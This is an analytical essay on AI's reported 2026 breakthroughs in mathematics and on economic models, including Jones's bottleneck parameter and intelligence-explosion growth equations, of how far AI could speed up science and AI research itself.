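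Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to any given size as precisely as possible.

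Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished Alpöge, including how many times to repeat a central construction. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to the timeline in the announcement, the work started from a result by OpenAI, a competitor, on 6 October and ended with the finished proof on 16 November, about six weeks later. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft of more than 900 pages that attempts a different proof without AI, but it is unfinished and has known problems.

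Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
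2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly the vetted statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those programs have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept an incorrect proof. This is far more checking than a human proof normally gets. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) points out that mistakes in published mathematics are common. Referees often cannot check a long paper line by line.

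An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. A bounded linear operator is a regular kind of rule for moving every point in such a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule must send some smaller flat slice of the space back into itself, not counting the slice that contains only the zero point. The model constructed a rule that sends no such slice back into itself. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

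Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version separately, and three checking programs accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, so a small error in the statement could have meant that the proof only established a known result.

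Three of these four results show that something can go wrong: a conjecture fails, a flow breaks down, a slice does not exist. Machines are well suited to searching for such examples because one success is enough. The Riemann proof is different because it establishes a statement about infinitely many zeros. A late November result on the complexity classes VP and VNP, two families of algebraic problems, is also different. Anthropic and OpenAI proved within hours of each other that the two classes are not equal, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw this as a step towards the much more important P versus NP problem, which is still open.

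### How often does AI succeed?

We cannot work out how often AI fails from its famous successes. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, the Fields medallist Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes and leave out their failures. They often do not disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped, and it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out these objections in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems.

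FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more controlled measure. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of unpublished research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of them and most leading models solved none, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. By then AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

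OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which might have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives some reason to think that this access did not explain the early gains. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author knows. Adamczewski and Bloom tested discovery on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who studies such problems, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to write a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

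OpenAI made a much larger attempt, and on 6 October it released hundreds of mathematical results from the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the model had tried, while others count more than 700 manuscripts. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was good at more than finding exceptions.

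| Test | Problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | Research-level, with answers known to their authors | 97.6% solved |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run of GPT-6 Astra | 68 open problems chosen for interest and difficulty | 3% solved |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | 9% solved at least in part |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because the problems and models were different, but in both, AI failed on most of the open problems it tried. Some of those problems were solved soon afterward. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions by late October, though its count includes solutions that people found without AI.

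A low success rate also matters less when attempts are cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, 4,000 attempts at $1,000 each would come to $4 million, or about $11,000 per result. At a university, $11,000 would pay a mathematician for a few months at most.

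The speed did reduce quality somewhat. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three others and repaired fourteen, although repairs are normal for new mathematics. The company published its prompts for only ten results, so Tao's complaint about undisclosed human help remains largely unanswered.

### Sciences that need experiments

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If so, the time a test takes becomes very important. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, but a new drug needs years of trials in patients.

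Machine learning is closer to mathematics than most sciences are, because its experiments are computer programs. In *Nature* in March 2026, Lu and colleagues described The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and writes the paper. The team picked three of its papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the AI's paper reported that a method for improving neural networks had not worked. A new doctoral student might produce roughly the same kind of paper. The system used much weaker models than those of late 2026, so the result is better evidence that AI can complete the whole research cycle than of how well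 it can now do so.

Some AI discoveries in biology and medicine have been tested in the laboratory. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to search a library of about 6,000 compounds for antibiotics. It picked out halicin, whose structure was unlike that of existing antibiotics. People did the laboratory work that produced the training data and later showed that halicin cleared infections in mice.

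A drug called rentosertib has gone further and been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of the drug with 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but a trial this small and short mainly tests safety. Establishing that the drug works would take a much larger trial.

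Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, shows that AI can propose a good one before an experiment. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had spent several years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and their experiments had confirmed the explanation. Before publishing it, they asked the system the same question. Within two days it ranked their explanation first among its suggestions. But people had chosen the question, and one of the laboratory's earlier papers contained part of the answer.

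In each of these biological cases, AI shortened the search for a good candidate, and people carried out the tests, which take most of the time. If an AI system proposed a thousand equally good drugs, doctors would still have to test each one in a trial.

### Is proof the important part of mathematics?

Even in mathematics, people disagree about how much AI has achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, accepts that AI is automating proof, as calculators automated arithmetic. But he ranks proof below choosing which questions to ask and founding new fields, and in August 2026 he saw very little evidence that AI could do either.

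Ord's argument about questions starts with their number. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but could not tell which ones mattered, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while skipping nearly all the dull ones.

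Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. A yes-or-no conjecture needs only one more bit of information, the answer, to become a theorem, so nearly all the information in the theorem was already in the question. This is ingenious, but information is a poor measure of effort. People spent 167 years looking for the one-bit answer to the Riemann hypothesis. Ord's formula also allows for questions whose answer is a proof, and then the answer can contain more information than the question. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, for example, but its proof ran to 17 million lines.

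Ord's examples of new fields include probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces. Someone could have explained the main ideas of modern geometry to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Such ideas let people ask questions they previously could not express, whereas proving theorems within an existing field soon brings diminishing returns.

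People posed all four of the famous problems that AI settled in 2026, which fits Ord's view. But this is weak evidence that AI cannot pose good questions, because the companies were asking their systems to solve known problems. Ord himself says there is little evidence either way. No benchmark measures the quality of questions, so developers lack an obvious way to train for it.

The Riemann proof could provide better evidence about new fields. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge says the argument descends from an earlier one by Stepanov and uses ideas from many parts of number theory. That sounds more like a connection than a new field. But mathematicians have had only two weeks to study the proof, and Williams says it is too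 long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, responds to Ord's observation by emphasizing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. Patel agrees with Ord that inventing group theory matters more to mathematics than counting unit distances, but he argues that people in many other fields mainly want results. AI companies, for example, care much more about whether a new training method works than about why it works. In such fields, AI could be enormously productive even if it could only solve problems people gave it.

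That reply seems right about what AI can accomplish, but it does not address the view that mathematics has a different purpose. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Kyoto University mathematician Benjamin Collas calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work. He argues that its real product is human understanding, which each reader has to rebuild and no machine can mass-produce. He compares a counterexample to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, because it does not show anyone where to look next. Someone still has to decide which definitions and objects are worth having.

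Klowden and Tao make a related argument about how mathematicians judge proofs. A good proof explains why a theorem is true and which steps overcome the main difficulty, so readers can see where else the method might apply. Experienced readers also use this explanation to judge whether the proof is likely to be right before checking the details. AI can prove a theorem without the reasoning that people have needed to discover and understand one. A Lean certificate shows that the proof is correct but does not provide this kind of explanation.

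*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof for human readers, which Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. So the world could be certain that the theorem was true while even specialists could not follow the whole argument.

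This gap may not last. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. AI can evidently help to digest proofs as well as produce them, although shorter code is not necessarily easier to understand. Thomas Bloom, who helped explain the unit-distance result, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes", because they had learned that deep number theory is more useful to the subject than they had suspected.

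In his lecture, Tao said that after someone proves a theorem, others must understand the proof and want to use it, and eventually it should reach the textbooks (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*). Engineers and physicists mostly learn from textbooks, not from recent papers. AI systems have depended on textbooks too, since their success in mathematics draws on centuries of carefully organised definitions. If results pile up faster than people can organise them, much of their practical value may arrive late.

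Collas defines understanding as human understanding, so by his definition an AI discovery wouldn't count as the product of mathematics until people had understood it. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether AI can find more truths than people can.

### Individuals, organisations and humanity

The number and range of AI's results are better evidence of whether it has surpassed humanity than any single famous solution. One solution is not enough to show this, since a mathematician can prove a new theorem without surpassing humanity.

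By that standard, AI has surpassed any individual mathematician at solving problems that people have already stated precisely. The October results alone cover most broad areas of mathematics, and nobody alive does research in all of them. There is also a good case that AI has surpassed research organisations at this, because no mathematics department has ever published hundreds of solutions to open problems in a day. The AI companies are themselves organisations that employ mathematicians, but most of those solutions needed only one prompt.

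Whether AI is ahead of humanity in mathematics depends on which people it is compared with. AI and its users probably settled more well-known open problems in the autumn of 2026 than all mathematicians working without AI did, although nobody has published a matching count of the human results. There is no such lead over mathematicians who use AI, because Alpöge was one of them. The AI systems also worked from questions, definitions and sometimes strategies that people had supplied, so the evidence supports a lead in the rate of solving problems but not in mathematical knowledge as a whole.

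The evidence is much weaker outside mathematics. The AI Scientist's paper met the standard of a workshop, which is well below that of the best machine learning researchers. In biology and medicine, AI can search a library of molecules faster than any chemist, but none of the three cases shows it making more confirmed discoveries than a good laboratory.

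## How much would more capable AI speed up science as a whole?

In biology and medicine, AI has found promising candidates quickly, but people have still had to test them at the usual pace. More intelligence speeds up a field only if thinking is what holds it back. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning the extra progress a field would get from extra intelligence if its laboratories, instruments and patients stayed the same. For each task, he wanted to ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

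Benjamin Jones, whose patent data illustrated the burden of knowledge, quotes this passage at the start of *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and builds a model that gives numerical answers.

### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, analysing them and writing up the results. People can do every task, while machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do only some. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and divides its money among the tasks to make as much progress as it can.

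How much AI helps then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them for the money, and a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). This parameter describes how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Jones takes an average of the output on all the tasks, and θ determines what kind of average it is:

*progress is proportional to (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)*

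When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which also gives the average speed of a journey. Someone who drives half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour and covers the other half instantly averages only 100, because the slow half takes just as long as before.

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one of them to a million. The result depends almost entirely on θ:

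| θ | Kind of average | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | About 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | Just under 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smallest value | 1 |

The harmonic average adds up the time each task takes per unit of output. A task that is already quick takes hardly any of that time, so speeding it up further saves almost no time.

### What unlimited ability would achieve

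In the United States and other rich countries, pay makes up about two thirds of R&D spending, so Jones usually sets the machines' share at one third. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the pace of research rises only 2.25-fold.

That figure is the product of two gains of 1.5. When θ is −1 and a laboratory has divided its budget well, each task's share of the spending is also its share of the delay. Making the machine tasks instantaneous removes a third of the delay, which raises the pace 1.5-fold. It also makes those tasks free, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget, rather than two thirds of it, on the other tasks, which raises the pace another 1.5-fold.

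Even a 2.25-fold speedup may be too high an estimate, because much of the machine share is spending on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, each gain shrinks to 1.2-fold and the pace rises 1.44-fold.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that people now do. If machines with unlimited ability also take over a quarter of human research tasks, the tasks left to people account for half of the original spending. Each gain is then 2, and research goes four times as fast. If they take over 90%, it goes 225 times as fast. The general rule is:

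*speed-up = (1 ÷ share of original spending on the tasks that remain)^(1 + 1/|θ|)*

Here |θ| is θ without its minus sign. The middle column below uses Jones's main setting, and the columns on either side use the same rule with weaker and stronger bottlenecks.

| What machines with unlimited ability do | θ = −½ | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.7 times | 1.44 times | 1.3 times |
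| All of today's machine tasks | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |
| Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold speed-up | 30% | 53% | 68% |

Jones reserves the term "transformative" for a tenfold speed-up, because growth rates rose by roughly ten to twenty times with the Industrial Revolution. At θ = −1, this is possible only once AI takes over about half of human research tasks, and at that point it needs nearly unlimited ability. If it takes over 60%, machines need to be about a hundred times as productive as today's, and at 80%, ten times is enough. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Amodei has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter",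 with millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed. By Jones's calculation, they would not speed research up tenfold if more than half of human research tasks had to happen away from a computer.

Automating more tasks would not be enough on its own either. If machines that now do half of all tasks took over the rest without becoming more cost-effective, the pace would rise only 2.25-fold. All these figures describe the initial jump, and Jones expects the lasting effect on growth to be smaller because ideas get harder to find.

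### Does a parameter from human teams apply to AI?

The value of −1 comes partly from research on people. In 2019 Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor used differences among the people on research teams to estimate θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found it below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but that is a large step, because researchers differ from each other far less than a person differs from an infinitely capable machine. A laboratory could also run more copies of an AI system on whichever task was falling behind, but a team can't copy a brilliant researcher to make up for a weak colleague.

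The machines researchers already use provide better evidence. Jones says that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster as a result. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, did not by itself speed up drug design very much either. These examples are good evidence that θ is below zero, but we cannot tell from them whether it is −½ or −2. In the table, that is the difference between automating 30% and 68% of human tasks.

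The model also takes the list of tasks as given, although new tools change what researchers do. In a published discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall writes that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the work. New instruments often create new tasks for people, such as deciding which of a million measurements to look at.

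Researchers can also change their work to suit AI. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped trying to make Claude do physics in the usual way and let it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first many of these connections were correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz had to work with specialists in each field to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about. Choosing suitable problems got around one bottleneck, but the specialists' judgement then became another.

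### When money cannot buy speed

One of the two gains in Jones's calculation comes from spending the savings on whatever remains slow. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, leaves this gain out. Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI cannot speed up*

Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds up pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. Duraisamy's guess for commercial aviation is 30%, because companies have to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace very expensive fleets. That would allow only a 1.4-fold speed-up. Jones's formula would give mathematics a hundredfold speed-up from the same 90%, because mathematicians could also spend ten times as much on the remaining tenth.

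Which answer is closer to the truth depends on what the slow work is. A company with more money can hire more technicians, but it can't make a disease progress faster to show whether a drug slows it down. It could still run ten trials at once instead of one and test ten times as many drugs a year, although patients would wait just as long for any particular drug. Parallel testing helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In particle physics, thousands of researchers may depend on the same accelerator, and a new one takes many years to build.

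Jones also assumes that doubling the budget doubles the pace, which leaves out the duplication effect. But budgets may grow, because governments and companies have a reason to spend more if AI makes each research dollar more productive. Every figure in the table would then rise in proportion. Extra copies of AI would not raise the figures, because the table already assumes that thinking is completely free. MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-million-fold growth in AI research effort amounts to making it almost free, so their calculation and Jones's differ mainly in whether the slow steps set a maximum speed.

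Jones expects the answer to vary by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so superintelligence could speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly. A later study that Jones co-led, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), puts numbers on the contrast. The study sorted 207,000 research sessions by field and task, surveyed 528 scientists and used an economic model to estimate how much more research the same budget could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives these results:

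| | With AI's current abilities | If AI did every non-physical stage |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so the ceiling for chemistry is lower. The figures are scenarios, not measurements. Even the first column assumes nearly all researchers adopt AI, and the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses. An error in those costs would matter most in chemistry, which needs the most equipment.

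### Where scientists say the delays are

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

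Saving seven hours a week is useful but far from transformative. Someone who works 45 hours a week could do about 18% more of the same work. Some of the saved time also goes on checking what AI produces. Codreanu told the journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the savings this way. A mathematical proof takes little effort to check, but in some fields checking the AI's answer means doing the experiment. To check a predicted protein function, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

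Scientists' survey answers about where they feel delays fit Jones's model, in which speeding up one task leaves the others as the limit. Nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. But the survey can't measure how many extra discoveries AI has produced or how strong the bottleneck is. A laboratory that doubled its testing would still build up a backlog if its hypotheses tripled. The backlog might also consist largely of mediocre ideas that AI has made easy to generate. Codreanu suspects that most are worth considering, but told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not examine their quality. The team also recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI.

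An experiment gives firmer evidence about output. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs programs. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social scientists rarely need a wet laboratory, so physical experiments are not the only thing that slows research after it begins. But six months is a short time to finish a paper, and free access changed habits only moderately, since 42% of the group that received it used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect of using AI is therefore probably larger than the measured effect of being offered it.

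*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of surveyed scientists, who all already used ChatGPT, expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Their answers are forecasts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the 250 respondents were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

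### Could AI speed up the experiments too?

People who expect faster progress reply that AI can improve the experiments as well as the thinking around them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so design a better next experiment. Suppose one in ten of the drugs a company tests works. If AI's advice raises this to one in five, the company finds twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even though each trial takes just as long. This gain is also limited. In this example it cannot exceed tenfold, because at that point every trial succeeds.

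In Jones's terms, this reply is about θ. The better AI is at choosing experiments, the more extra thinking can make up for a shortage of testing, and the weaker the bottleneck becomes. Jones suggests that researchers could measure this effect by varying how much work goes into each task in a benchmark of many research tasks and seeing how the overall result changes.

Choosing which ideas to test is itself a hard problem. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every simulation and every round of debate between AI agents costs money, so the agents have to decide which ideas to examine further before any reach a laboratory. Codreanu is hopeful that AI could score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh an easy test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an important one. About half of the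 scientists in the survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If more experiments succeed because researchers are asking easier questions, that doesn't mean science is progressing faster.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that once took a doctoral thesis to work out. But Duraisamy estimates that producing the data behind it took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work, and AI weather forecasting relied on more than fifty years of work on simulators and ways of using sensor data. AI can therefore replace experiments most easily in fields that have already done many of them. A new field or an untested question offers much less to learn from.

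Automated laboratories could speed up science further, because robots would take over some of the physical work that remains in Jones's model after AI has done all the thinking. In 2026, robots can do only a narrow range of that work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built fully virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Robots can work all night, but experiments that involve growing cells still have to wait for the cells to divide.

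Some AI systems that might direct such laboratories are still being tested in simulations. In June, ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, published a benchmark for Albert, an AI scientist that explores virtual worlds with hidden rules. In each world, Albert has three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to work out a theory. Its developers used mock instruments to avoid the difficulty of connecting it to real ones. They stress that the benchmark tests how well Albert searches for an explanation, not whether it can make discoveries in a real laboratory.

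So the reply is right that experiments don't have a fixed speed, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a modest gain. AI can already help people choose what to test, and in a few data-rich fields it can replace tests. Outside mathematics and software, the largest numbers in Jones's table would require robots to take over most physical research, and there is little sign of that yet.

### From separate fields to science as a whole

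Going from single fields to science as a whole requires another average, and the kind of average matters here too. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, fast fields can make up for slow ones. Jones expects slow fields to hold back the total, because people use the products of many fields together. Someone cured of heart disease can still die of cancer or develop dementia, so a much longer healthy life requires progress against many diseases. The two positions concern different measures of progress, and the amount of new knowledge could grow enormously while living standards and lifespans rose much more slowly.

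Even a small speed-up would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones considers a rise in productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about what the 1.44-fold speed-up would bring. Over 150 years, this would raise living standards nearly fiftyfold instead of about fifteenfold. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so a single jump in AI's abilities would probably not sustain the higher rate for that long. AI would have to keep improving, and AI research may face weaker bottlenecks than most sciences because it is a computational field. Codreanu notes that such fields can generate and test ideas entirely on computers, given enough compute and good data.

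## Could AI that does AI research make progress feed on itself?

An AI company that makes its systems better at AI research can use them for the next round of research, whereas finding a better catalyst doesn't give chemists any more chemists. This is the loop Good described in 1965, and its strength depends on how much of the research the systems do. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design software, but people still did most of the design work, so each improvement contributed only a little to the next. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of AI R&D, so that each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

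AI can speed up its own progress by improving hardware or software. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. New chips take years to design, manufacture and install, whereas a company can start using a better model almost as soon as it has one. Much of the recent debate is therefore about whether software progress could keep accelerating even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

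Researchers can measure part of this progress by how much less compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects such measurements. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run a leading image-recognition program fell by a factor of 18. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen faster, partly because chips have become cheaper. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

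### The standard model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of technology, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how they do it. The equation is

*Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)*

A is the efficiency of AI, or how much research it does with a given amount of compute, and Ȧ is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ and β measure the two kinds of diminishing returns, the duplication effect and the depletion effect respectively. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency reduces the percentage growth that the same workforce can achieve by 24%.

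Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

*Ȧ/A = δL^λ A^(−β)*

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as technology advances, because the easy ideas have already been found. This is why the chip industry had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain its pace of improvement.

Now suppose AI can do all of AI R&D as well as people can, and that the compute available for running it, C, is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

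*Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)*

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, because the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the input multiplies efficiency, and therefore the number of AI researchers, by about 2.8. The loop then returns more than went into it. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 under the same condition but otherwise gives different numbers.)

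Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That is about 13% less time if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and about 15% more if the values are reversed. This difference compounds with each doubling. The table starts from Forethought's six months and follows ten doublings, which together make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ and β | r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
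|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 years | 1.7 months |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 10.1 years | 21 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. Many growth processes look exponential at first and then level off, and physics limits how efficient an AI system can be, so r must eventually fall below 1. The equation could still describe AI progress well for several years before then, and a great deal could change in that time.

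Ord also points out that in the model, AI researchers become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous, but no smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because developers could also use their AI researchers to make smarter systems and would presumably choose the best mix of the two.

The table also leaves out the initial jump in research labour. If full automation replaced a few thousand human researchers with a few million artificial ones, labour would grow a thousandfold before any feedback began. With λ = 0.4, as in the bottom row, this alone would make progress sixteen times as fast. The pace would then decline, since r is below 1, but the ten doublings would take about eight months instead of ten years. Years of progress in a few months would count as an intelligence explosion, so one could happen even with r below 1.

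### What values of r fit the evidence?

The model suggests a way to estimate r from history. When the research workforce grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too, and r is efficiency's growth rate divided by the workforce's. If the number of researchers doubles every two years while efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill made estimates of this kind for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. But the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, are very wide. They run from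 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last rules out a loop that fades.

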